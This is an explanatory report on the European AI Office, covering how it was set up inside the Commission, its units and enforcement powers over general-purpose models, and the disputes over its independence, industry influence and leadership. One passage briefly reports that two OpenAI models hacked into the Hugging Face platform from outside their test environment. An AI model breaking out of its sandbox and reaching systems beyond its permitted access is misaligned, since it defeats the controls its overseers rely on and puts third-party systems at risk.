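# The European AI Office: its creation inside the European Commission and the disputes over its independence, leadership and capacity

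## What is the AI Office, and why was it placed inside the Commission?

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and coordinates the application of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The Commission created the Office by a decision of 24 January 2024 (the Decision) and placed it in one of its departments. The Office has no legal existence apart from the Commission. Article 3(47) of the AI Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission and provides that any reference to the Office means the Commission.

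In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for an independent body. Seven months after that vote, the Commission set up the Office within its own structure instead, and much of the later argument about the Office stems from this difference.

### Who makes the law and who enforces it

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The Parliament, made up of directly elected members (MEPs), and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, can each amend a proposal, which becomes law only if both accept the same text. In practice, negotiators from the Parliament and the Council meet in private, with the Commission taking part, and reach a political agreement that the two institutions then formally adopt.

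The AI Office is part of the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), one of the European Commission's departments, which are called directorates-general. DG CONNECT's staff "support, fund and regulate" digital technologies, according to the Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* page.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as one that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Act sorts these systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts strict duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Chatbots and some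 other systems carry lighter transparency duties, and the rest face almost no specific obligations. The duties fall mainly on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops a system or model and places it on the EU market. *Regulation 2024/1689/EU* (2024), from the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, explains that they apply whether or not the provider is based in the EU.

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which companies build into many products. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because these models could cause harm on a large scale, which the Act calls "systemic risk".

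National authorities supervise most AI systems. In each member state, a market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market and can demand documents, run evaluations and impose fines, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The AI Office alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers justified this by citing "centralised Union expertise and synergies at Union level" in a recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law (European Commission, *Recital 162*).

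It makes sense to have one supervisor for AI models at EU level. One model may underlie thousands of products in all 27 countries, a handful of companies make the most capable ones, and few people know how to test them. If 27 authorities each examined the same model, most of that effort would be wasted. AI components in lifts, by contrast, go to officials who have checked lifts for decades. But these reasons don't show whether the EU supervisor should be the Commission or a body outside it.

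The split is also complicated because models are built into systems. Under the original rule, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, the AI Office supervises a system when the same provider supplies both the system and its underlying model. The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs on its own models, while a national authority supervises a hiring tool that another firm builds on one of those models.

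In July 2026 Parliament and Council extended the AI Office's supervision through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Office now also supervises systems whose maker belongs to the same corporate group as the maker of the model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback*, reported that Italy, Germany and others wanted to limit the Commission's new powers and exclude sensitive areas. The final text, on the European Commission's *Article 75* page, makes some exceptions to the rule on shared providers. National authorities still supervise systems in critical infrastructure, in the administration of justice and in products already covered by EU safety law, along with certain systems of police, border authorities and financial institutions.

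The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the rules for general-purpose models are among the first to be enforced. The Commission's powers over the providers of these models began on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

### From an AI Board to an AI Office

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, contained no chapter on general-purpose models and no central supervisor. *Proposal for AI Act* (Gross, 2021), a set of slides from DG CONNECT's unit A2, presented the plan to member states in October 2021. National authorities had the "key role for implementation". A European Artificial Intelligence Board would handle coordination and exchange between them, and the Commission would chair the Board and act as its secretariat.

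The Parliament's co-rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, were the MEPs responsible for drafting its position and negotiating on its behalf. They proposed replacing the Board with an AI Office "a little short of a new EU agency", according to a report by the Brussels news site Euractiv, cited by PYMNTS. The Office would have its own legal personality, funding and staff, and would be independent but accountable to Parliament and Council. It would mostly help national authorities, but when they disagreed badly over which of them should handle a case, it would have to issue a binding decision within three months.

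Conservative MEPs and some member states had already objected to an AI agency on budgetary grounds, according to Competition Policy International's *EU Looks To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments*. On 24 February 2023 the co-rapporteurs circulated a revision of their own proposal. Bertuzzi (2023), in *AI Act*, wrote that the Office's role was now "significantly downsized", possibly because of concerns about resources. The Office would support joint investigations, collect expertise and share good practice, while the Commission would make the binding decision in the most serious disputes. The Office would still make that decision where a system followed all the rules but posed a severe risk, an inconsistency that Bertuzzi attributed to the political negotiations.

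The shift towards the Commission began inside the Parliament, eleven months before the Decision, but the principle of independence survived. The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. According to its summary of that vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the AI Office "should be an independent body of the Union", with its seat in Brussels. It would advise and coordinate national authorities, mediate between them and coordinate joint investigations. The summary mentions no power for the Office to investigate or fine a company on its own. The European Parliament (2024) published the full amendments in the EU's Official Journal on 23 January 2024, by coincidence one day before the Commission adopted the Decision.

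The Council of the EU (2022), the other lawmaker, took a different approach. Its draft opened the governance part with the AI Board, as the Commission's had. It also provided for a European pool of experts, an idea that Bertuzzi traced to data protection law. Governments were thus willing to share expertise at EU level, but they seem to have been less willing to share authority.

Negotiators reached agreement on the AI Act on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023. On 30 January 2024 the Commission told member states in *Next steps for the AI Office* (2024) that this agreement had introduced the Office's role and that the Office would enforce the rules on general-purpose models from within the Commission. Euractiv's *EU Commission readies establishment of AI Office* (2024) describes this as a demotion from a near-agency to a part of the Commission, "albeit with a separate budget line". The agreement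 also kept the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives that advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently. Under the article that artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, one of those representatives chairs the Board and the AI Office provides the secretariat. The Commission had planned to chair the Board itself.

Cost and speed probably explain the choice of the Commission better than the official reason, central expertise, which an agency could also have provided. An agency needs its own legal basis, budget, seat and staff, and some MEPs and governments had already objected to the cost. The Commission could begin with its own decision and existing staff. The office's job had also changed, from mainly coordinating national regulators in the version Parliament voted for in June to investigating some of the world's largest technology companies in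 the version that came out of the December talks. The Commission already supervised several of these companies under EU laws on online platforms and digital markets.

*European Commission launches artificial intelligence office to enforce new rules* (Greenacre, 2024) describes the Office as embodying the Parliament's idea, which is about half right. The Parliament got the name and the centralised enforcement, and the Office has stronger powers over general-purpose models than the one in the June summary, but it is not independent. Under *Article 88* of the AI Act, the Commission has the exclusive power to enforce the rules on these models. It must entrust the work to the AI Office but stays free to organise itself as it likes.

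### The Decision of 24 January 2024

Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, signed the nine-article *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office*. Article 1 establishes the Office as part of DG CONNECT's administrative structure. According to Recital 6, the Office is subject to the department's annual management plan.

Under Article 2, the Office's main mission is to implement and enforce the "forthcoming Regulation", meaning the AI Act. The Office also contributes to the EU's position in international AI initiatives, encourages policies that draw economic and social benefit from AI, and monitors AI markets and technologies. Finally, it supports the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI, with the EU's competitiveness as an explicit aim. It is unusual for a supervisor to have a duty to speed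 up the industry it supervises, though DG CONNECT as a whole has the same double role.

Article 3 sets out the Office's supervisory work in fifteen items. The Office develops methods and benchmarks for testing general-purpose models, especially very large ones with systemic risks. It watches for unforeseen risks and responds to alerts from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. It also investigates possible infringements, including by evaluating models and collecting complaints. If an investigation calls for a decision, the Commission makes it, and the Office's task is "assisting in the preparation of decisions of the Commission". Other items are more administrative, such as drafting guidelines, helping member states set up test environments for new AI systems, and running the secretariat of the AI Board. The Office also encourages the drafting of codes of practice,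 which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act.

Under Articles 5 to 7, the Office works with other Commission departments, and particularly with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, an existing Commission research group, to test models. It must also set up ways to cooperate with other EU bodies and agencies. It promotes the EU's approach to AI abroad and contributes to international agreements.

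These cooperation clauses touch on a dispute that Commission officials were having at the time. On 23 January 2024, the day before the adoption, Euractiv reported on a leaked draft. The Office's autonomy was still a "sensitive" question inside the Commission, it reported, because it was unclear whether the Office would have political objectives of its own or be an extension of the unit responsible for the AI Act. Euractiv understood that, after an internal consultation, officials had added wording to stop the Office from interfering with the competences of other Commission departments. The published text includes such wording in recital 7, under which the Office's creation is "without prejudice to the functions of other Commission departments" and the Office operates according to the Commission's internal processes.

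In footnote 6, attached to that phrase about internal processes, the Commission states that the AI Office is not a "European Office" within the meaning of the Financial Regulation, the EU's budget law. That law defines a European Office as a distinct administrative structure that the Commission sets up, alone or with other EU institutions, for specific cross-cutting tasks. The Publications Office is one example. Despite its full name, the European AI Office does not have even this status, which is itself well short of being an agency.

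In recital 8, the European Commission wrote that the Decision had to enter into force "as a matter of urgency", before the AI Act was adopted, so that preparations for the Act could start as soon as possible. It added that it might revise the Decision once the Act was in place.

### Four starting dates

Accounts of when the Office began differ, because four separate events each have some claim to be the start.

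| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 January 2024 | The Commission adopted the Decision |
| 21 February 2024 | The Decision entered into force |
| 29 May 2024 | The Commission presented the Office and its structure to the public |
| 16 June 2024 | The new units began to operate |

Sources give different dates for the Office's creation, and none of them is wrong. Kroet (2024) wrote in *Commission to look for head of AI Office* that the Commission set up the Office in February. Bonini (2024) wrote on 29 May that it had "officially been born". The data.europa.eu article *The European AI Office* puts the launch in June.

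Between February and June the Office existed mostly on paper. A Commission spokesperson told Kroet that until the formal adoption of the AI Act, DG CONNECT's policy units A1 and A2 were carrying out the Office's tasks "with their current hierarchies". A2 had presented the Act's governance plan to member states in 2021. During those months, the Office was an extension of the existing unit, one of the two possibilities Euractiv had described in January.

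The AI Office had existed in law for more than five months when the AI Act, which it enforces, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Member states had approved the Act's text on 2 February, according to *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (Munch, 2024). The Parliament followed on 13 March, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May. The lawmakers treated the Office as already established, and Recital 148, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, names the Decision as the act that created it. The AI Board first met on 10 September 2024, according to the European Commission, although Euronews (2024) had expected the meeting in June.

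### The units

The Commission announced five units on 29 May 2024. The text of its press release, as CDE Almería's *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* reproduces it, describes their work as follows:

- Regulation and Compliance works with member states on the uniform application of the AI Act and contributes to investigations and sanctions.
- AI Safety identifies the systemic risks of very capable general-purpose models, looks for ways to reduce them, and works on evaluation and testing.
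- Excellence in AI and Robotics funds research and development and coordinates GenAI4EU, a programme to bring generative AI into European industry.
- AI for Societal Good runs international projects in areas such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis.
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination oversees the EU's AI strategy, follows investment and promotes the uptake of AI by businesses.

A sixth unit, AI in Health and Life Sciences, had been added by mid-2025, when data.europa.eu described the Office a year after its launch. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page still listed the same six units in May 2026. The structure also includes two advisers under the head of the Office, one for international affairs and a lead scientific adviser, whose role is to guide the scientific work on general-purpose models. Two of the six units, Regulation and Compliance and AI Safety, work mainly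 on supervision under the AI Act. The other four mostly fund AI, apply it or promote its use.

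## Is the AI Office independent?

By law, the AI Office is part of the Commission and so cannot be independent of it. One fear is that commissioners, who are politicians, will interfere in cases against AI companies. Another is that the companies have too much influence on the people who supervise them. The Commission also wants Europe to use more AI, which could make its officials reluctant to take a model off the market. Making the Office a separate agency would have put some distance between it and the commissioners, but it could still have been close to industry or keen to promote AI.

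### What the Parliament asked for and what it got

In its June 2023 amendments, the European Parliament proposed an AI Office structured much like an EU agency, with a management board, a secretariat under an executive director, and an advisory forum of companies, unions, civil society groups and academics. Each member state's supervisory authority would have one vote on the board. The Commission, the EU's data protection supervisor, its cybersecurity agency and its fundamental rights agency would each have a seat but no vote.

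The Commission decision that created the AI Office contains no rules on who appoints the Office's head, whether the head may take instructions, or how the Office answers to Parliament, so the Commission's ordinary rules apply.

| | Parliament's text, June 2023 | The Decision, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | Yes | No, the Office is part of DG CONNECT |
| Who appoints and removes the head | The management board | No specific rule, so the Commission does |
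| Instructions to the head | None from any government or other body | No protection; DG CONNECT's management plan covers the Office |
| Budget | The management board adopts it | The Commission provides staff and money from DG CONNECT and an existing programme |
| Answering to Parliament | The Office is accountable to Parliament and Council, and its director attends hearings | No specific rule; the Commission as a whole answers to Parliament |
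| Final decisions | Mostly national authorities and the Commission | The Commission |

Parliament's safeguards had limits, and the ban on instructions did not affect the powers of the board or the EU institutions. National authorities held all the votes on the board, so the Office would have depended less on the Commission and more on the member states. Parliament tried to address this by requiring the national authorities to act independently too, and by barring board members from having commercial interests in anything the Act covers. Article 70 of the final Act still requires national authorities to be independent and impartial, but Article 88, which gives the Commission its powers over general-purpose models, contains no such requirement.

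Parliament's office would also have been much weaker. Parliament's text gave it no power to impose fines, either in the nineteen tasks listed in Article 56b or in the articles on investigations and penalties. The Office would monitor foundation models (which the Act now calls general-purpose models), hold regular talks with their developers and keep a record of large training runs. If an infringement was likely to affect at least 45 million people in more than one country, national authorities could use their own powers to investigate jointly, and the Office would coordinate them. Member states would set the rules on penalties, and their authorities would report their fines to the Office once a year. The maximum fine for most breaches involving a foundation model was €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

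The Office would have had one decision of its own. If a national authority acted against a system that complied with the Act but still posed a serious risk, the Office would have decided whether the measure was justified. But the next paragraph of the amended article refers to this as the Commission's decision, so it was unclear which of them would decide.

In effect, the December 2023 agreement traded independence for power. Parliament seems not to have regarded its own design as final. Its 2023 text would have required the Commission to report, two years after the Act began to apply, on whether the Office needed more powers, and after five years on whether the EU needed an agency. The final Act also requires reviews by the Commission, which must evaluate parts of the Act and report to Parliament and Council by 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Article 112* page. The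 Commission will therefore be reviewing a law it enforces itself.

### From a request for documents to a fine

A case can begin when a company that builds a product on someone else's model complains to the Commission that the model's provider has broken the rules (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). The scientific panel can also send the Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk.

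The Office usually talks to the provider first. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it may open a "structured dialogue" before the Commission formally requests documents or other information. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work. Although the article assigns these requests to the Commission, the Office sends them. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

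The Office can test a model itself if the documents don't settle whether the provider complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. Article 92 of the AI Act requires it to consult the AI Board first, but it does not need the Board's consent. The Commission then requests access to the model and may appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for this access, lets the Commission ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves) and any level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the company cannot see what the evaluators are doing. These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing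 Act*.

The next step is corrective measures, which only the Commission can request under *Article 93* of the Act, though the Office may again hold a dialogue with the provider first. The Commission can ask the provider to comply with its duties, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, or, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission may make them binding and end the matter there. In urgent cases, the July 2026 rules let the Commission keep a model off the market as an interim measure, without waiting for these steps, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears, on a first look, to have broken the Act.

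Finally, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it shows that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Christoph (2026) calculated in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Christoph gives a lower maximum for companies that withhold information or refuse access to a model, but the European Commission's *Article 101* applies the same maximum to them.

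Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider also gets access to the file, though not to the Commission's internal documents. Article 94 gives providers general procedural rights throughout, including the right to be heard.

The Office therefore does much of the work on a case, while the Commission takes the decisions that bind a company. Evaluating models is the strongest power that the Act assigns to the Office by name, but it too legally belongs to the Commission. Article 92(1) names the AI Office, yet the Commission wrote in the first recital of the July 2026 rules that the article empowers "the Commission" to conduct evaluations. This is correct because the Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission.

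### Can commissioners influence a case?

The EU treaties require commissioners to be independent of governments and to take no instructions from them. On paper, this protects the AI Office against pressure from Paris or Berlin, but not against the commissioners' own priorities. A commissioner who thinks a fine would be badly timed can legally try to delay or reduce it.

These priorities include relations with the United States, where most of the companies concerned are based. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a Politico report that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, would keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. Virkkunen also said that the EU would keep enforcing its rules. The Commission both conducts these talks and decides on fines for American companies, so it has to weigh one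 against the other, which the head of an independent agency would not have to do.

Concern about the Commission's control over AI oversight predates the Office. Under its 2021 proposal, the Commission would have chaired the AI Board, called its meetings and prepared its agenda. The Board would also have needed the Commission's consent to its rules of procedure. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to this degree of control in a joint opinion that year. They argued for a body free of political influence. Parliament added a reference to the opinion at the start of its amended text. The opinion concerned an advisory board, but its argument applies more strongly to an office that prepares fines.

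Defenders of placing the AI Office inside the Commission can argue that this made it quicker to set up, which is a good reason for starting it there but a weaker reason for keeping it there.

There is also a legal argument against giving an agency exactly the Commission's powers. In its *Meroni* judgments of 1958, the EU's Court of Justice held that an institution may not delegate wide discretionary powers to another body. It was more flexible in a 2014 case about the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), ruling that an EU agency can take binding decisions if the law defines its powers precisely and courts can review them. Deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk, and whether Europeans should lose access to it, takes a lot of discretion, so a court might have objected to an agency with those powers. But the case law doesn't rule out an agency altogether, and ESMA already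 fines credit rating agencies. Lawmakers could have let an agency evaluate models and impose fines under detailed criteria, and left the Commission to decide whether to withdraw models from the market.

The Commission already has a similar role under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Act's duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, followed by cases against TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others, as Christoph recounts. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year. They show that the Commission will open cases against powerful companies, including American ones, but it is harder to tell whether politics affects how fast a case moves or how it ends.

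Review by the EU courts mainly protects the companies. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under Article 101. Critics of the Office's position worry more that the Commission won't impose fines, in which case the Court has no fine to review. The July 2026 rules offer a small remedy. If proceedings began with a complaint from a company that builds on the model in question, the Commission must hear that company before it closes them. Members of the public can also complain about a suspected infringement, but these rules don't give them the same right to be heard.

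The scientific panel, which the Commission appointed in 2026, offers some outside scrutiny. Its members must be independent of AI providers, and an alert from them would make it awkward for the Commission to ignore a dangerous model but would not oblige it to act. Marcelin (2026) notes in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that the Commission also selects the panel's members. The panel is better placed to check the Office's scientific claims than to protect the Office from the commissioners.

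### Influence from industry

The clearest rules on independence from AI companies apply to the outside experts who may evaluate models. Before appointing an expert, the European Commission must consider whether they share ownership, management, staff or resources with a provider, and any contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout. The company under evaluation can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection is clearly justified. Members of the scientific panel can skip the selection procedure but must still undergo these checks. The Office's own officials come under the general conflict-of-interest rules for EU staff.

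Companies can also influence the rules before anyone enforces them, and many complaints about the code of practice concern this. In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model providers had privileged access to the drafting, including their own workshops with the experts who chaired it. The Commission explained that the providers had these workshops because the code was mainly addressed to them. This is reasonable up to a point, since a voluntary code is useless if no company signs it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, according to Christoph, while Meta did not.

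The code also affects how the Office treats a company afterwards. Christoph explains that the Commission promises in its guidelines to trust signatories more, while other providers can expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A company that gets a duty softened in the code may therefore benefit twice, from the lighter duty and from the credit for accepting it. As a modest safeguard, Parliament's 2023 text would have given national authorities the right to attend the Office's regular talks with model providers and contribute to them.

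In June 2026 a dispute about industry influence involved the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, who had chosen Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of the German industrial company Siemens, as the EU's first special envoy for industrial AI. Bertuzzi reports in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* that 41 centre-left MEPs, led by Brando Benifei, asked the Commission to publish the envoy's mandate, the selection procedure and its assessment of possible conflicts of interest. They also asked what would prevent one company from gaining undue influence over EU AI policy. Some lawmakers said that Siemens had tried to weaken the AI Act while they were negotiating it.

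Four campaign groups, including Transparency International EU, went further and called on the Commission to revoke the appointment. *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) summarises their complaint of 10 June, which cited Snabe's position at Siemens and earlier advisory roles at Google Cloud and the AI company C3.ai. The groups also cited Snabe's seats on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies power generation for data centres, and the investment fund Temasek.

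The Commission replied that the post was unpaid and would end on 31 March 2027, and that Snabe had suspended his roles at Google Cloud and C3.ai. It did not consider the Siemens chairmanship a conflict of interest. It also said safeguards were in place but, according to the MEPs, did not specify them.

As envoy, Snabe advises the Commission on how to get industry to use AI faster, but is not part of the AI Office and has no role in supervising models. The affair is therefore poor evidence of industry influence on the Office itself. It is better evidence of how the Commission, which takes the final decisions in the Office's cases, judges conflicts of interest. The Google Cloud role matters more for those cases than the Siemens one, because Google is a major provider of general-purpose models.

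### Supervising AI while promoting it

When MEPs questioned the appointment, the Commission's digital spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission was "fully behind the AI Act" and that the envoy was there "for the other side", meaning innovation. The AI Office is responsible for both the Act and innovation, since Article 2(2)(c) of the Decision requires it to speed up the use of AI and to promote "innovation ecosystems" with companies and start-ups.

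The European Commission also funds the Office. Under Article 8 of the Decision, it pays the Office's operating costs from the artificial intelligence part of the Digital Europe Programme, which funds the spread of digital technology. The Office's officials are existing or redeployed DG CONNECT staff. Parliament's version required only that the Office have enough money and staff for its tasks.

The Office's two aims, regulating AI and promoting its uptake, usually don't conflict. Virkkunen argues that innovation-friendly regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on, and a company choosing an AI model may well prefer one that a regulator has examined. The aims do conflict when a model looks dangerous and thousands of European businesses already rely on it, because withdrawing it would damage the uptake that the Office has a duty to support. The United States faced a similar problem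 with nuclear power, and in 1974 it split its Atomic Energy Commission so that the same agency would no longer both promote and license reactors.

The office Parliament proposed would also have done more than enforce the Act. Its tasks would have included advising on the uptake of AI and on Europe's competitiveness, helping to set up test environments, and informing the public about AI's benefits and risks. Parliament put the promotion of "human centric and trustworthy" AI at the start of the Act's first recital, but did not give the office a duty to speed up the use of AI.

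The Office prefers to talk to companies first. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and plans to use formal powers where these are not sufficient. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor contrasts this with calls for strong enforcement from the European Data Protection Board and the EU's fundamental rights agency. The Office's double role could explain its preference, but a supervisor with no interest in promoting AI might well start the same way, because the companies know far more about their models than anyone else does.

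Benifei wants the Office to be more forceful. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face, outside their test environment. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The criticism is fair because the Office relies on dialogue with companies, which works only if they tell the Office what it needs to know.

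## How were its leaders chosen, and why did MEPs object?

In spring 2024 MEPs pressed for an open search for a leading expert to head the AI Office. The Commission, which appoints the Office's managers, gave the job to Lucilla Sioli, the official who already ran its work on AI. The Office then went 18 months without a head for its AI safety unit and about two years without a lead scientific adviser.

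### The choice of a head

In March 2024 Kroet reported that the Commission would start selecting a head only once the AI Act had final approval, probably in May. It would follow its ordinary procedures for managers, which give Parliament no chance to question candidates or vote on them. The two names circulating were Dragoș Tudorache, the Parliament's co-rapporteur on the Act, who was not seeking re-election that June, and Sioli, then the Commission's director for AI and Digital Industry.

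On 11 April, Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss (2024) put a priority question to the Commission, titled *Selection procedure for and profile of the director*. Kim van Sparrentak is a Dutch Green, Svenja Hahn a German liberal and Axel Voss a German Christian Democrat, so the concern crossed party lines. Of the three, only Hahn belonged to Tudorache's political group, so the question is hard to read as a campaign on his behalf.

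The three MEPs wanted the director to be an international expert with a proven record and a deep understanding of AI technology and AI governance. They wanted someone who would work with academics, civil society and small companies, run a workplace that could attract and keep talented people, and "stand strong in the face of unprecedented lobbying efforts". The MEPs asked what the selection procedure would be, how the Commission would attract top international candidates, and whether the candidates would be available for public hearings in Parliament.

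The request for hearings was the most ambitious of these. Parliament holds hearings for future commissioners and the future heads of several EU agencies, but not for the Commission's directors, who are career officials. In its 2023 text, Parliament had proposed an independent AI Office whose head would attend hearings. The three MEPs were asking for something similar after losing the argument over independence.

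The Commission disclosed little over the following weeks. Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) reported on 16 May that Roberto Viola, the head of DG CONNECT, would not give details of the selection. Digital Watch's *Leadership vacancy stalls EU AI office development* reported that the office still had no leader two months after Parliament had passed the Act, although the Commission had identified 64 things for the office to deliver. Three MEPs had complained about the recruitment's progress and lack of transparency.

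Officials then gave conflicting signals about timing. Sioli told a business conference on 15 May that an official communication would come "in the next couple of weeks", once the commissioners had approved an internal reorganisation. Kroet reported in *Clarity on head of AI Office likely after summer* that EU officials said on 23 May that it might not be clear who would lead the Office until after the summer. The Commission named Sioli to lead it on 29 May.

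Sioli's appointment fits neither of the timetables the Commission had given. In March, the Commission said selection would begin after the Act's final approval, which came on 21 May and left eight days for the whole procedure. By May, it was saying that it would look for candidates only after the Act had appeared in the EU's Official Journal. The Act had still not appeared there in June, as IAPP's *A view from Brussels* noted, and by then Sioli already had the job.

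The most likely explanation is that the Commission did not treat the post as new. Kroet's *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge* described the Office as a restructuring of an existing unit. When a department reorganises a directorate, the director can usually stay without a competition. This would also explain the speed. But if so, talk of a future search for candidates was misleading, and the MEPs had good reason to complain about transparency, whatever they thought of Sioli.

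### The case for an insider

Sioli had been an EU official since 1997 and knew the work the Office was taking over. According to IAPP, a Commission official told a conference in June 2024 that the AI Act was part of a strategy going back to 2018 and that the Office would continue some of the work already in progress. Kilian Gross, who became head of the Regulation and Compliance unit, knew the law even better. He and his team had drafted the Commission's original proposal, according to EBRAINS's *Kilian Gross*. The first bans under the Act were months away, and a newcomer would have spent much of that time learning how the Commission works.

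By the MEPs' criteria, Sioli was strong on governance but weaker on technology. Her two doctorates are both in economics, according to *Lucilla SIOLI*, a biography from IHI, an EU health research partnership. Tudorache would not obviously have been a better match. He was a politician who had negotiated the Act and understood its politics, but he was not an AI scientist.

It is harder to say who would best have resisted lobbying. Many of the people who know advanced models best have worked for the companies that make them, and some will want to do so again. A career official has less reason to please a future employer in the industry, but depends on the Commission for promotion, so appointing one does not ease the worry that commissioners could interfere in cases.

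The Commission could also have met most of the MEPs' requests and still chosen an insider. It could have advertised the post, published its criteria and let Parliament question the candidates before appointing Sioli. Hearings would probably have had to wait until the autumn because European elections were due on 6 to 9 June, but the Office could have worked under an acting head until then, as it was already doing in practice.

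By the end of the year, Voss had moved on to a complaint about staff numbers. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024) accused the Commission of a lack of ambition and wrote that only a small team was working on the code of practice. Voss does not criticise the choice of Sioli in the article.

Sioli still leads the Office. *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology*, an encyclopedia article, lists her as its director in 2026.

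### Eighteen months without a head of AI safety

When the new structure took effect in mid-June 2024, four of the five units had heads. Gross led one, Cécile Huet led AI and robotics, Martin Bailey led AI for societal good, and Małgorzata Nikowska led innovation and policy coordination, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). The AI safety unit had no head, and the post of lead scientific adviser was also vacant. An internal source expected announcements in the summer.

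The news outlet Contexte reported that Tudorache would take over the safety unit, and Table.Media (2024) repeated the report on 13 June, but he never took up the post. His appointment would have been odd by the standards of the April question, since the safety unit needs technical knowledge more than any other unit does.

The post of AI safety head stayed vacant until 19 December 2025, when Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the Commission had filled it. Delescluse had two decades of experience in digital policy, whereas Paul Christiano, whom the United States made head of AI safety at its own institute within months of founding it, was a former OpenAI researcher. The head of a unit does not have to be its best scientist, and someone who knows how to get decisions through a large administration may be more useful in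 the job. But choosing a head with that background makes the scientific adviser more important.

The delay came at a bad time because the rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 and providers started signing the code of practice that summer. That autumn, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that both posts were still empty.

The Office was also about to lose Gross, by then its deputy director as well as head of Regulation and Compliance. On 26 November 2025 the Commission announced that he would become director for enabling and emerging technologies, according to MLex's *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission* (2025). The two units that mainly supervise companies therefore both faced a change of head less than a year before the Commission could use its powers over model providers.

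### The search for a scientist

The lead scientific adviser was meant to have considerable influence. Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence* reported that the head of the Office would work under a scientific adviser's guidance. Under the later vacancy notice, the adviser would lead the scientific approach to general-purpose AI "on all aspects of the work of the AI Office", focusing particularly on testing models alongside the safety unit.

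The Commission first looked for a lead scientific adviser among existing EU staff, MLex reported in *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. More than 100 days after the Office was set up, Petropoulos and Reddel of the think tank Centre for Future Generations argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that this was a mistake.

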